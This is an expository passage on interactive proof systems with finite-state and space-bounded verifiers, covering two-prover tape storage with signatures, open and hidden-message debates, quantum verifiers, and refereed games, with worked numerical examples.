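Suppose a tape has three cells holding 1, 0 and 1, with the head on the middle cell. The verifier codes each digit as itself, but adds 2 to the digit under the head, so the tape becomes 1, 2, 1. Let $q=11$, $a=3$, $b=5$ and $r_0=7$. Each prover stores a share, a random number and a signature for every cell.

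| Cell | Code | Prover 1 stores | Prover 2 stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9, 3, 5 | 3, 8, 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4, 6, 6 | 9, 1, 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 10, 2, 8 | 2, 10, 3 |

For the middle cell, the shares 4 and 9 add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Prover 1's signature for that cell is $3\cdot4+5\cdot6+8=50$, which is 6 modulo 11, where 8 is the random number that prover 2 stores for the first cell.

Suppose prover 1 changes its share of the middle cell from 4 to 5. The cell would then read 3, a 1 instead of a 0. The verifier accepts the change only if the signature also goes up by $a$, from 6 to 9. Prover 1 doesn't know $a$, because every signature it holds includes a random number it has never seen. All eleven values of $a$ look equally likely, so it guesses the right signature with probability 1/11. Changing the random number as well doesn't help. If a prover changes its share by $\Delta m$ and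 its random number by $\Delta r$, the signature must change by $a\,\Delta m+b\,\Delta r$, and exactly $q$ of the $q^2$ possible pairs $(a,b)$ fit any given guess. With $q=1{,}009$, the verifier catches the first alteration with probability at least 1,008/1,009.

Two provers with a prearranged plan do no better. The first entry they alter always follows an unaltered one, so the verifier checks it against the correct $r_{i-1}$. The $r_{i-1}$ term also stops them from skipping a cell or swapping two. The verifier picks a new $r_0$ for each pass in case both provers return the whole tape as it was one step earlier, when all the signatures agreed with each other. With the new $r_0$, the first old signature will almost certainly be wrong.

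### Every recursive problem

To check a recursive problem, the verifier reads the input once, copies it onto the stored tape and runs a program for the problem there. It accepts if the program accepts. If the provers are honest, the verifier makes no mistakes. If the right answer is "no", the provers must alter the tape to avoid rejection, and the verifier catches them with probability at least $1-1/q$.

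This simple verifier could still run forever if the provers make a lucky guess. Condon and Lipton report that the verifier can be made to halt with probability 1. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2012) gives one way to do this, using a restart technique from Feige and Shamir's work on opposing provers. After every exchange the verifier tosses a coin, and after tails it starts the computation over, in this case with new secret numbers. If an honest run takes $N$ exchanges, each attempt has probability $2^{-N}$ of getting that far. By then the program has halted or a prover has altered something, in which case the verifier has probably caught it. So the verifier eventually halts, and when the claim is false, each attempt is at least $q-1$ times as likely to end in rejection as in acceptance. With these restarts, the expected running time is exponential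 in $N$.

A second prover provably makes a finite-state verifier more powerful. With one prover, the verifier can decide only problems solvable in alternating doubly exponential time, and some recursive problems take far longer. Condon and Lipton note that a third prover adds no further power.

### Why the class stops there

Condon and Lipton credit Feige and Shamir with proving that such a verifier can decide only recursive problems, however many provers it has. An ordinary program can find the answer to any of these problems by search. For $T=1,2,3,\dots$, it lists every plan the provers could follow in the first $T$ steps. The list is finite because each prover has finitely many possible message sequences to answer and finitely many symbols to answer with. For each plan, the program calculates the verifier's probabilities of accepting and rejecting within $T$ steps. It answers "yes" if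 some plan makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/2, and "no" if every plan makes the verifier reject with probability above 1/2.

If the claim is true, an honest plan makes the first search succeed for some $T$. Now suppose the claim is false but the second search never succeeds. Then for every $T$, some plan keeps the probability of rejection at most 1/2. These plans form an infinite tree in which each plan has finitely many continuations, so the tree has an infinite branch. That branch is a complete strategy against which the verifier rejects with probability at most 1/2, which contradicts strong acceptance.

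Under weak acceptance, the search is guaranteed to end only when the answer is "yes", so the limit rises to the recursively enumerable problems. One prover is already enough for all of them.

The program can calculate these probabilities because the verifier tosses fair coins. Dimitrijevs and Yakaryılmaz let the verifier use a coin whose bias can be any real number between 0 and 1. The binary digits of the bias can then encode the answer to every instance of a problem, even a problem that no program can solve. To read the $k$-th answer correctly with probability at least 3/4, the verifier tosses the coin $64^k$ times and looks at one digit of the number of heads. For the third answer, this takes 262,144 tosses. A finite-state verifier can't store the counters this requires, but the provers can, so every language has a two-prover proof of this kind. This doesn't contradict Feige and Shamir's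 bound, because the uncomputable answers are built into the coin.

The recursive limit also depends on the provers being classical. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved MIP* = RE, which means that provers who share entangled quantum particles can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every true instance of a recursively enumerable problem. That verifier has polynomial memory, and its extra power comes from the provers' entanglement rather than from storing data with them.

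### Polynomial time

With two provers, a finite-state verifier that must finish in expected polynomial time can check exactly the languages in NEXP. A two-prover verifier with polynomial memory can check the same languages, so reducing the memory to a constant does not shrink this class.

A polynomial-time machine can simulate the finite-state verifier without a new protocol, cutting off unusually long runs. Conversely, the finite-state verifier can simulate an ordinary two-prover verifier by storing that verifier's tape with the same two provers. It writes its coin tosses on the tape, reads each question from it, sends the question to the intended prover, and writes the answer back. A polynomial-time computation needs only polynomially many passes over a tape of polynomial length.

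Here the provers must not be able to read the tape. The ordinary protocol works because prover 1 doesn't know what prover 2 is asked. Every question is on the tape before the verifier sends it, so if prover 1 could see half the cells, it might learn enough about the other conversation to coordinate false answers. A program for a recursive problem has no such secrets, because it tosses no coins and each prover could work out the whole run from the input. The timing of the messages must not reveal anything either. To ensure this, the verifier can pass over the whole tape at every step, wherever the head is, and take the same number of steps before each question.

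Signatures with a fixed $q$ add at most $1/q$ to the ordinary protocol's error. They don't by themselves bound the average running time, because provers who guess one signature correctly might keep the verifier running indefinitely. The restart technique would take too long, so proving Feige and Shamir's theorem about polynomial time requires more than this sketch.

With one prover, a finite-state verifier limited to polynomial time can verify only languages in PSPACE, so a second prover lets it verify more languages if PSPACE and NEXP differ.

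### What the provers must not share

The verifier's secrets are safe only while the provers are isolated. In the example above, suppose prover 2 tells prover 1 two of its random numbers, the 8 from the first cell and the 1 from the second. Prover 1 can subtract them from its own signatures in the second and third cells, which gives

$$4a+6b=9,\qquad 10a+2b=7 \pmod{11}.$$

The only solution is $a=3$, $b=5$. Prover 1 can now change any of its shares and sign the result correctly. With $q=1{,}009$ the leak would be two ten-bit numbers, and those 20 bits would be enough for a tape of any length. The verifier also can't store the tape with a single prover this way, because that prover would hold both columns of the table.

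Kilian and Rubinfeld (1992), in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers*, study a related weakness for polynomial-time verifiers. Earlier work had shown that two isolated provers are equivalent to one prover whose memory is wiped after every question. Kilian and Rubinfeld show that a verifier can tolerate a prover that remembers $s$ bits from one question to the next. The verifier first repeats the original protocol until its error is very small, and records the conversation. It then picks a question at random from the $m$ it has asked and asks it again, repeating this step $3m$ times and rejecting if any answer has changed.

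At any moment, a prover with $s$ bits of memory behaves like one of $2^s$ fixed functions. The verifier makes the original error at most $2^{-s}/6$, so the probability that at least one of these functions could cheat consistently is at most 1/6. If none can, at least one of the prover's answers differs from the record, whichever function it is using. The verifier misses every such difference in $3m$ attempts with probability at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent.

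A finite-state verifier can't use this repair as is, because it can only store the record with the provers, and even a short leak makes that storage unreliable. A prover whose memory is wiped couldn't store the tape at all.

The verifier's coins must be private too. If both provers saw every toss, each could work out $a$, $b$ and all the verifier's messages to the other. They could then act as a single prover who sees the verifier's coins, and such a prover can't even prove to a finite-state verifier that a string is a palindrome. The theorems treat each prover as a fixed function, but letting the provers toss their own coins, even shared ones before the proof starts, wouldn't improve their chance of cheating successfully. Some outcome of those coins gives them at least the average chance of success, and they could agree on that outcome in advance.

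### When the verifier sends nothing

The verifier has to send a tape to the provers to store it, so it can't do this if it only listens. Condon's survey leaves open exactly which problems a finite-state verifier can check when it only listens to two provers and can move its head both ways over the input. Her bounds are very far apart, since such a verifier can check every problem in nondeterministic linear memory and nothing beyond the recursive problems. Demirci and colleagues note that one prover who only talks already reaches the lower bound, so this bound doesn't show that the second prover helps. The upper bound for one such prover is much lower, at nondeterministic doubly exponential time. Condon thought at least one of the two-prover bounds could surely be improved.

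## Two opposing provers who hear everything

In a debate, the two provers no longer cooperate. One, called the prover, argues that the answer is "yes", and the other, called the refuter, argues that it is "no". In an open debate, each sees everything the other sends, so the verifier doesn't need to keep them apart. It also doesn't ask them questions. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2015) uses a model in which the prover and refuter take turns writing one symbol each, and the verifier reads the transcript once, in order.

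A verifier decides a problem by open debate, with error $\varepsilon<1/2$, when two things hold:

1. If the right answer is "yes", some prover strategy makes the verifier accept with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the refuter writes.
2. If the right answer is "no", then for every prover strategy there is a refuter strategy that makes the verifier reject with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

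With a single prover, the verifier has to catch every lie by itself. In a debate, it can rely on the refuter to expose a false claim, so the second condition holds only if the refuter plays well. If the side with the right answer plays badly, the definition doesn't guarantee that the verifier will reach the right answer.

When the verifier tosses no coins, an open debate is equivalent to an alternating machine. Two players choose the steps of an alternating machine, and in a debate they can name those steps in their messages. The verifier carries out each step and rules against any player who names an illegal one. Conversely, an alternating machine can simulate a verifier without coins by letting its first player choose the prover's symbols and the opponent choose the refuter's. Neither simulation needs noticeably more time or memory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper on debates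 between AI systems, traces the idea of unlimited debaters convincing a polynomial-time verifier back to Chandra and colleagues.

### The formula game

The standard example of such a debate is a game on a quantified Boolean formula. Each variable has a quantifier, either "for every" ($\forall$) or "there exists" ($\exists$). The players set the variables in the order their quantifiers appear, with the refuter setting the $\forall$ variables and the prover the $\exists$ variables. The prover wins if the chosen values make the formula true. The quantified formula is true exactly when the prover can win however the refuter plays.

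Consider the statement "for every $x$ there is a $y$ with $y$ different from $x$", where both variables are true or false:

$$\forall x\,\exists y\;\;(x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot y).$$

The refuter chooses $x$ first, and the prover always wins by choosing the opposite value for $y$. Swapping the quantifiers changes only the order of play. The prover now has to choose $y$ first, and the refuter wins by copying it, so the statement "there is a $y$ that differs from every $x$" is false.

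Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is PSPACE-complete. A log-space program can translate any problem in PSPACE into this one, so a verifier that can referee the formula game can decide every problem in PSPACE.

### Verifiers without coins

The equalities for alternation immediately give most of the classes that a verifier without coins can decide from a one-pass transcript.

| Limit on the verifier | Problems it can decide |
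|---|---|
| constant memory | the regular languages |
| logarithmic memory | P |
| polynomial time | PSPACE |
| polynomial memory | EXP |
| exponential time | EXPSPACE (solvable in exponential memory) |

The debate gives a finite-state verifier no extra power. Suppose the verifier has $k$ states and reads its input once, from left to right. An ordinary finite-state machine can read the same input from right to left. For each of the $k$ states, it stores one bit recording whether the prover could win if the verifier were in that state at the current point, and it updates these bits with each new symbol. So $2^k$ states are enough to decide the problem from right to left, and at most $2^{2^k}$ to decide it from left to right. Replacing a five-state verifier might take about four billion states, which is still a finite number. Ladner, Lipton and Stockmeyer proved in 1978 that the verifier still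 decides only regular languages if its head can move both ways.

A log-space verifier can referee any game whose configurations fit in its memory, but the formula game doesn't fit. Take

$$\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\exists x_3\;\;(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_2\lor\lnot x_3).$$

The refuter sets $x_1$, the prover sets $x_2$ and $x_3$, and then the verifier has to check the three brackets, or clauses. It needs to remember three values for this formula, but 1,000 for a formula with 1,000 variables. The players could repeat the values as the verifier needs them, but then a player could change one. The opponent would notice and object, but the verifier could not tell whether the objection was justified, since a dishonest player could make the same objection against an honest one. Unless P = PSPACE, no other debate format solves this problem, because a log-space verifier without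 coins can decide only problems in P.

### Debates with a written record

The verifier can settle such disputes if it can reread the transcript. A short derivation shows that log-space verifiers without coins can then decide exactly the languages in PSPACE when the transcript has polynomial length.

The players play the formula game, so the transcript lists each variable's value once. When they have finished, the verifier checks the clauses one at a time, as it would with a re-readable certificate for satisfiability, and rejects if any clause is false. For 1,000 clauses and 1,000 variables, this takes a few dozen bits of memory.

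The verifier can't decide anything beyond PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can explore the possible debates one branch at a time, run the verifier on each finished transcript, and work out who wins under best play. Each run is short because the verifier has only polynomially many configurations.

Re-reading therefore raises the class from P to PSPACE for debates, just as it raises the class from NL to NP for certificates. For a person judging a spoken debate, the work tape corresponds to a notepad. A judge who can write down only a few positions and counts can settle only questions in P, but adding a written record of the debate lets the same judge settle every question in PSPACE. A judge with enough paper to copy out the whole debate could do this without the record. The record must be one that neither side can alter, because otherwise the judge could again hear two conflicting accounts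 of what someone said earlier.

The judge doesn't have to check every clause either. If the refuter must name a clause it says is false, the judge can look up only the variables in that clause. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a judge's effort by the number of bits it has to read.

### Following one secret clause

A verifier can use hidden coin flips in place of a written record. Suppose a formula has 1,000 clauses with at most three variables each, and the verifier has logarithmic memory and can read the transcript only once.

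1. The verifier secretly picks a clause at random.
2. The players play the formula game. The verifier stores the values of the variables in its clause as they go by, and ignores the rest.
3. At the end of the game, the verifier rejects if its clause is false. Otherwise it picks a new clause and the players start again.

The verifier accepts if its clause comes out true in every game. If the quantified formula is true, the prover can satisfy all 1,000 clauses every time, so the verifier never rejects. If it is false, the refuter can make at least one clause false in each game, and the verifier is following such a clause with probability at least 1/1,000. After about 6,900 games, the chance that the verifier has never followed a false clause is at most about 1/1,000.

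As with the hidden cell in a single prover's recitation, the verifier has to choose its clause before the game and keep it secret.

Demirci and colleagues prove the general theorem with a debate about an alternating machine. The prover and refuter choose the machine's steps, and the refuter also writes out each configuration. The verifier follows one secret position from each configuration to the next. It never accepts a false claim, and it can reject a true one only if the refuter falsifies a configuration in every debate and is never caught.

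In open debate, polynomial-time verifiers can't decide any language outside PSPACE, however many coins they toss, because a program with polynomial memory can search all the debates and, at the end of each, count the coin outcomes that lead to acceptance. Log-space verifiers with hidden coins and polynomial time therefore decide exactly the languages in PSPACE.

Such a verifier can check only NP when it listens to a single prover without asking questions. It can reach PSPACE either by questioning the prover or by listening to both the prover and a refuter.

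Condon proved that if both players can see the coins, a log-space verifier can decide only problems in NP, even with unlimited time. As with a single prover, one of the prover's best strategies is a table with one reply for each configuration. The table serves as an NP certificate because linear programming can find the refuter's best replies to it. A verifier limited only by polynomial time is no weaker when it shows its coins, since it can decide every problem in PSPACE without using coins.

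### Logarithmically many coins

Picking a clause takes about ten coins, so 6,900 games take about 69,000 coins. Demirci and colleagues show that $O(\log n)$ coins are enough for all of PSPACE. They adapt the two-list protocol that Condon and Ladner used for NP.

In the first list, the players set the variables in the order of the quantifiers, and each player states the values of its own variables for every clause in which they appear. In the second list, they repeat these statements clause by clause. The verifier makes the same checks as before, but computes separate fingerprints for the two players. If the formula comes out true, the verifier compares the prover's two fingerprints, and the prover loses if they differ. If the formula comes out false, it does the same for the refuter.

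The verifier only needs to check the apparent winner. The honest player makes the same statements both times, so a dishonest player can win only by changing its statements.

In the example with three variables, suppose the refuter sets $x_1$ to true and the prover replies with $x_2$ false and $x_3$ true. All three clauses are then true. To win, the refuter changes its second list and says that $x_1$ is false in clause 1. With the earlier codes, its statements were 111 and 121 in the first list and are 110 and 121 in the second. The two fingerprints are

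$$(r+111)(r+121)\quad\text{and}\quad(r+110)(r+121)\pmod{1031}.$$

They differ by $r+121$, so they agree only if the secret number $r$ is 910. Since $r$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,023, the refuter's change goes undetected with probability 1/1,024.

A log-space verifier that tosses only a constant number of coins can decide only languages in P. As with a single prover, a log-space machine can simulate the verifier on all outcomes of the coins in parallel. Here the machine is alternating, and it can give every simulation the same debate because the verifier sends no messages.

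### The quantified max word problem

Condon's max word problem asks how large a product of matrices one player can make by choosing the sequence. In the quantified version, two players choose the matrices. The input gives a set of matrices for each player, two vectors $v$ and $w$, the order of turns and a threshold $c$. The first player wants

$$vM_1M_2\cdots M_kw^T>c,$$

and the second wants to prevent it. The matrices and vectors from the earlier example show how the order of turns matters. The sequence $AA$ gave 0, $BA$ gave 1/2, $BB$ gave 3/4 and $AB$ gave 1. Suppose both players may use $A$ or $B$. If the first player moves first, it should choose $B$, since its opponent would answer $A$ with another $A$. The result is $BA$, or 1/2. If the opponent moves first, its best choice is also $B$, and the first player answers with $B$ to get 3/4.

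Demirci and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. They translate a debate into matrices, as Condon did for one-way proofs. Each symbol a player can write has its own matrix, and multiplying the matrices for the symbols in a debate gives the probability that the verifier accepts it.

As in Condon's problem, repetition widens the gap between the products for true and false claims, so even a rough estimate of the best guaranteed product is hard to compute. No polynomial-time program can estimate this product to within a factor of $n^c$, for any constant $c$, unless P = PSPACE.

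### A constant number of coins in constant memory

A finite-state verifier with a constant number of hidden coins can decide every language in P by open debate, but only those in NL with a single prover. The debate proof reuses the method of imagined heads from the single-prover case. The prover still reports what every head reads, and the verifier secretly follows one of them. But the heads now belong to an alternating machine, so the prover chooses the existential moves and the refuter chooses the universal ones.

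If the prover lies about some other head, the verifier may carry on with a computation that never ends. Demirci and colleagues therefore run only one simulation, and get an error just below 1/2. With eight heads, their verifier first rejects outright with probability 7/16, and otherwise runs the simulation. It accepts a true claim with probability at least 9/16. It rejects a false one with probability at least

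$$\tfrac{7}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac{65}{128},$$

so it may be wrong almost half the time. They could make the probability of wrong acceptance as small as they liked, but only by letting the verifier run forever on some false claims.

In 2026, Gezer removed this limit by letting the refuter concede a round. The refuter hears every report, so it concedes as soon as the prover lies about a head. The verifier rejects if the lie was about the head it is following, and otherwise starts a new round with a newly chosen head. With eight heads, the verifier misses each lie with probability at most 7/8. After 52 rounds, which use 156 coins in all, the chance that it has missed every lie is below 1/1,000. If the claim is true, an honest prover wins every round, so the verifier always accepts.

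The verifier is sure to halt only if the honest side follows its prescribed strategy. If the refuter notices a lie but doesn't concede, the round may go on forever. Gezer leaves open whether the risk that the verifier runs forever can be made small for every pair of players.

### What two qubits add

When both players can see the verifier's coin flips, a finite-state verifier can decide some nonregular languages but none outside NP. *Debates with small transparent quantum verifiers* (Yakaryılmaz, Say and Demirci, 2014) shows that adding two qubits lets the verifier decide every recursive language, even though the players see all its coin flips and measurement results.

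Two qubits have four basic states, each with a number called an amplitude. The square of an amplitude is the probability of finding the qubits in that state when the verifier measures them. The verifier uses the amplitudes to compare configurations by subtraction, as in Yakaryılmaz's log-space protocol.

Both players recite the run of a program that decides the problem. Since they want opposite results, their recitations must differ somewhere. At the first difference, the verifier tosses a coin to choose which player to follow. It encodes each configuration as a number in base $m$, where $m$ is larger than the number of possible symbols. For each symbol, it multiplies one amplitude by $m$ and adds the symbol's digit. Another amplitude holds the number for the configuration that should have followed from the previous one.

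At the end of the configuration, the verifier computes the difference between the expected number and the player's number. For example, if $m=10$, the expected number is 3,527 and the player's number is 3,427, the difference is 100, and the verifier rules against that player with probability proportional to $100^2$. If the numbers are equal, this probability is zero. When the recitation ends, the verifier adopts the program's result with probability proportional to 1.

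The amplitudes also shrink by a constant factor with every symbol, so all these probabilities are tiny and most measurements make the players start again. Any false step changes the number by at least $m$, so the verifier is at least $m^2$ times as likely to catch it as to adopt the false result. The error is therefore at most $1/(m^2+1)$, or 1/101 for $m=10$.

An ordinary coin-tossing machine can also encode a long string as a probability. But it can't do the subtraction, because probabilities are never negative and so can't cancel the way amplitudes can.

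The second player is needed to make the verifier halt. A single prover can convince a verifier with the same two qubits of every true instance of a recursively enumerable problem, but only under weak acceptance. This is because a dishonest prover can recite a configuration that never ends, which keeps the verifier running forever. In a debate, the honest player's configuration ends, so the two recitations differ at that point. If the verifier then follows the dishonest player, a measurement eventually makes it restart. If it follows the honest player, it has a small chance of reaching the right decision. Every attempt has this chance of success, so the verifier halts with probability 1.

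Qubits also help when the verifier must never make a mistake. In that case, coins don't help an ordinary finite-state verifier, because any fixed sequence of tosses would work as well. It therefore decides only regular languages. With two qubits, a finite-state verifier can decide every problem solvable in time $2^{O(n)}$ without error. It rules against a player it is following only when it catches a false step, and it uses the input to measure the length of each configuration so that neither player can send one that is too long.

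The protocol for recursive languages can take an extremely long time, but qubits also help in polynomial expected time. One qubit is enough for debates about palindromes, which no ordinary finite-state verifier can judge in polynomial time. With two qubits, a verifier can decide whether the length of its input is prime. The refuter tries to show that it isn't by dividing the length into equal blocks. For 15, it sends $aaabbbaaabbbaaa$. The verifier checks the total length by moving its head along the input. To compare neighbouring blocks, it rotates a qubit by $\sqrt2\,\pi$ for each letter of one block and back by the same angle for each letter of the next. The qubit returns to its starting state if the blocks are equal; otherwise, a measurement detects the difference with probability at least $1/(2n^2)$. The verifier repeats the test and occasionally stops and rejects.

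The prover stays silent in this debate, and only one side speaks in each of the polynomial-time examples that Yakaryılmaz and colleagues give. They ask whether there is any problem that such a verifier can decide in polynomial time only if both sides speak.

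## Two opposing provers with hidden messages

In an open debate, a finite-state verifier without coins can decide only the regular languages, which it can decide without any help. The debate is far more useful if the refuter can send the verifier messages that the prover doesn't see. The refuter can then secretly tell the verifier which part of the prover's account to check. A dishonest prover doesn't know which part that is, so any lie it tells could be caught.

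The refuter may hide all or only some of its messages. It still sees everything the prover writes, and the verifier still sends no messages. Demirci and colleagues express the prover's ignorance by requiring it to write the same next symbol in any two debates that have looked the same to it so far. If the refuter hides everything, the prover's strategy is a fixed text.

### A secret mark

Take a program with four memory cells, each holding 1. The program moves from left to right, changes each 1 to 0, and accepts if any 1 is left at the end. It never accepts, because its run is

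$$\underline{1}111,\quad 0\underline{1}11,\quad 00\underline{1}1,\quad 000\underline{1},\quad 0000,$$

where the line marks the program's position. A dishonest prover claims that the program accepts, and recites

$$\underline{1}111,\quad 0\underline{1}11,\quad 01\underline{1}1,\quad 010\underline{1},\quad 0100.$$

The program should have erased the second cell in its second step. The refuter secretly marks that cell in the second configuration. The verifier stores the marked symbol and its neighbours, and from these it works out that the cell must hold 0 one step later. If the input also has four symbols, the verifier can find the cell again by moving its input head one place for each symbol it receives. It finds a 1 there and rejects.

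A prover that can't see which cell is marked has to get every cell right. If it could see the mark, it would erase the second cell correctly and leave the third one unerased. Letting the refuter mark one cell in every configuration wouldn't stop it from cheating, because it could still lie about an unmarked cell, for instance by changing the first cell back to 1.

The refuter makes its mark before the prover lies. The definition allows this because it only requires that, for each strategy of a dishonest prover, some refuter strategy beats it. Here the refuter can mark any of 16 cells (four in each of the first four configurations). A refuter that couldn't predict the prover's text could mark a cell at random and catch a lie with probability at least 1/16. In an exponentially long run that probability would be negligible, so the theorem depends heavily on the refuter knowing the prover's plan.

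### What the verifier can decide

| Limits on the verifier | What the refuter hides | Problems it can decide | How the debate works |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant memory, no coins | everything | NSPACE($n$): linear memory, with guessing | The refuter marks a cell, and the input head finds the same cell one step later. |
| constant memory, no coins | some messages | time $2^{O(n)}$ | The players play a game with linear memory, in which the refuter moves openly and marks cells in secret. |
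| constant memory, constant number of coins | everything | PSPACE | Several imagined heads measure longer distances, and the verifier secretly follows one of them. |
| constant memory, constant number of coins | some messages | EXP | The imagined heads check a game with polynomial memory. |
| logarithmic memory, polynomial time | some messages | PSPACE | The refuter's secret messages replace the coin tosses of a single-prover proof. |
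| polynomial time, no coins | everything | $\Sigma_2^p$ (defined below) | The prover writes one text, and the refuter answers it. |

The first two results are from Peterson and Reif's *Multiple-person alternation* (1979), and Demirci and colleagues proved the next three. The last result follows from earlier work on time-limited games.

A counting argument shows why a finite-state verifier without coins can't do better. With five states and an input of 1,000 symbols, it has about 5,000 configurations. A prover who hears nothing from the refuter knows only which of these the verifier might be in. An ordinary program can store this set in about 5,000 bits, guess the prover's next symbol, and update the set for every symbol the refuter might write. The prover wins if all the possibilities end in acceptance, so linear memory with guessing is enough. If some of the refuter's messages are open,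 the prover learns more about the verifier's configuration from them. The sets then become the positions of an open game with linear memory, and an ordinary program can find the winner in time $2^{O(n)}$.

### Games of incomplete information

This method of replacing positions with sets of positions comes from Reif's *Universal games of incomplete information* (1979), which studies games where each player sees only part of the position. These games include "blindfold" games such as Battleship and Mastermind, in which one player's moves never change anything the other can see.

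If an open game needs $S$ bits of memory, with $S$ at least $\log n$, a program can find the winner in time $2^{O(S)}$, as with alternating machines. If the game has hidden information, the program may have to consider every set of positions, which takes time $2^{2^{O(S)}}$. For blindfold games, memory $2^{O(S)}$ is enough. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) describes games that cannot be solved much faster.

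With more players, the result depends on how the members of a team share information. *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) considers teams whose members can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Each further level of ignorance adds one exponential to the time needed. The time is doubly exponential with one player who can't see everything, and triply exponential with two such players at different levels. If two teammates each see something the other doesn't, as isolated cooperating provers do, the problem can become undecidable, even for a game that needs only constant memory.

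### Coins and hidden marks

With one head, a verifier can measure only a fixed multiple of $n$ cells. With two heads, it could count to a million on an input of 1,000 symbols by moving the second head one place each time the first crosses the input. With $k$ heads, it could check configurations of $n^k$ cells. As in open debates, the verifier simulates the extra heads, using a constant number of coins to choose one to follow secretly. This raises the classes to PSPACE and EXP.

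In an open debate, the prover reports what the heads read. Here the refuter must do so, because the head positions would reveal to the prover which cell the refuter had marked. A lie about a head may keep a simulation running forever, so the verifier can run only one, as in the first open-debate protocol of this kind. The verifier's error can therefore be close to one half.

With an unlimited number of coins, a finite-state verifier can still check everything in PSPACE or EXP, and Demirci and colleagues make the error as small as they like. The refuter now marks a cell in one configuration and what it says is the same cell in the next. To find out whether the marked positions $j$ and $k$ are equal, the verifier uses a version of Freivalds's test with three sets of coins:

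- $40j+10$ coins for the first mark;
- $40k+10$ coins for the second mark;
- $20(j+k)$ coins for the comparison.

The verifier accepts if either of the first two sets is all heads. If only the third set is all heads, it compares the marked symbols and decides. Otherwise the debate continues. If both marks are at position 5, the sets have 210, 210 and 200 coins, so the verifier is about 500 times as likely to compare the symbols as to accept without comparing them. If a dishonest refuter marks positions 5 and 6, the sets have 210, 250 and 220 coins, so the verifier is over 1,000 times as likely to accept as to make the misleading comparison.

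### When time is short

Secret messages can also replace coins. A log-space verifier with no coins can decide only P in an open debate, but it can decide all of PSPACE in polynomial time if the refuter can hide messages. Demirci and colleagues build on single-prover proofs for PSPACE, in which a log-space verifier with hidden coins questions the prover. In the debate, the refuter secretly supplies the coin tosses and openly announces the questions that follow from them. The verifier runs the single-prover protocol on these tosses and rules against the refuter if it announces a wrong question.

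When the claim is false, at least one sequence of tosses exposes the prover, and the refuter chooses it. The original protocol must accept an honest prover of a true claim with certainty, because the refuter would choose any sequence of tosses that led to rejection.

Hidden messages can't let a polynomial-time verifier decide any language outside PSPACE, even if the verifier has polynomial memory and tosses coins. Such a verifier can save the whole transcript, so the refuter can leave a blank for each secret message and fill in the blanks after the prover has finished. This turns the debate into an open one, and a program with polynomial memory can find the winner.

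Hiding all the messages may weaken a polynomial-time verifier. Without coins, it can then decide only $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of problems that ask whether some short text passes a quick test against every possible short reply. With open debate, the same verifier can decide PSPACE, which most researchers expect to be a larger class. An honest prover may need to see the refuter's messages. For example, to defend the statement "for every $x$ there is a $y$ different from $x$", the prover has to know which $x$ the refuter chose.

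### Refereed games

In a refereed game, a polynomial-time verifier questions both sides, and neither side hears the other's conversation. This makes it useful for the players to choose at random. Suppose the verifier asks each side for a bit and accepts if the bits match. A player who hears the other's bit before choosing can always win. When neither hears the other, any fixed choice loses to some choice by the opponent, but a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does.

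*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) therefore lets each side choose its strategy at random before the game. If the claim is true, some random strategy for the prover must win with probability at least 2/3 against every refuter. If the claim is false, the refuter must have a strategy that limits every prover's chance of winning to at most 1/3. Unlike in a hidden-message debate, the refuter needs one strategy that works against all provers, so it can't rely on knowing the prover's plan.

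Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, reports Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian's results on what these games can decide. If the verifier asks each prover one question, sending both at the same time, the games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, they decide exactly those in EXP. Gutoski and Watrous (2004) noted in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that little was known about the cases in between. Games with a constant number of rounds might give PSPACE, EXP or something between them.

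Privacy prevents a program from solving the game one branch at a time. In an open game, the best move at any position depends only on what can happen afterwards. In a private game, a player must give the same reply in all positions it cannot tell apart. A reply that wins in one of these positions may lose in another, so the program has to consider them all together.

Listing every strategy would take too long. A player who answers yes or no to 100 questions may have to plan for about $2^{101}$ histories of questions, and there are about $2^{2^{101}}$ such plans. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo avoided this by assigning a probability to each sequence of questions and answers a player might go through, instead of to each plan. This gives a linear program of exponential size, which an ordinary algorithm can solve in exponential time. The method works because each player remembers its own conversation.

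For the other direction, a short program for the verifier can describe an exponentially large game. Solving a game whose payoffs are written out in full is as hard as any problem in P, and solving one described by a short program is as hard as any problem in EXP. But this hardness result is for deciding whether the prover's chance of winning is at least 1/2, and when the claim is false that chance may be only very slightly below 1/2. Feige and Kilian showed that polynomially many rounds can widen the gap to 2/3 for true claims and 1/3 for false ones. Their proof turns a computation into polynomials, as the sum-check protocol does.

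The players' memory also affects the result. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that if the prover can't remember its whole conversation but the refuter can, the class becomes NEXP, the same as for two isolated cooperating provers.

### Reif's question

A finite-state verifier that can talk to both sides is even more powerful. In the debate with secret marks, a prover can recite a configuration that never ends. A verifier that only listens needs a special check to detect this, and Demirci and colleagues' check works only if the program's memory is polynomially bounded. A verifier that can speak can instead use Shamir and Feige's restart technique, telling both sides after each coin toss whether to continue or start again. Eventually an attempt lasts so long that one side must have lied. This lets the verifier decide every recursive problem and halt with probability 1. Demirci and colleagues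 show that this still works if the refuter hears everything the prover says, as long as the prover hears nothing from the refuter.

If the verifier may run forever on false claims, it can handle every recursively enumerable problem. Feige and Shamir used their results on such verifiers to answer Reif, who had asked for a method of deciding whether a given player in a two-player game of incomplete information has a strategy that is expected to win. Condon reports that they proved the problem undecidable, even for a class of games considered "reasonable".

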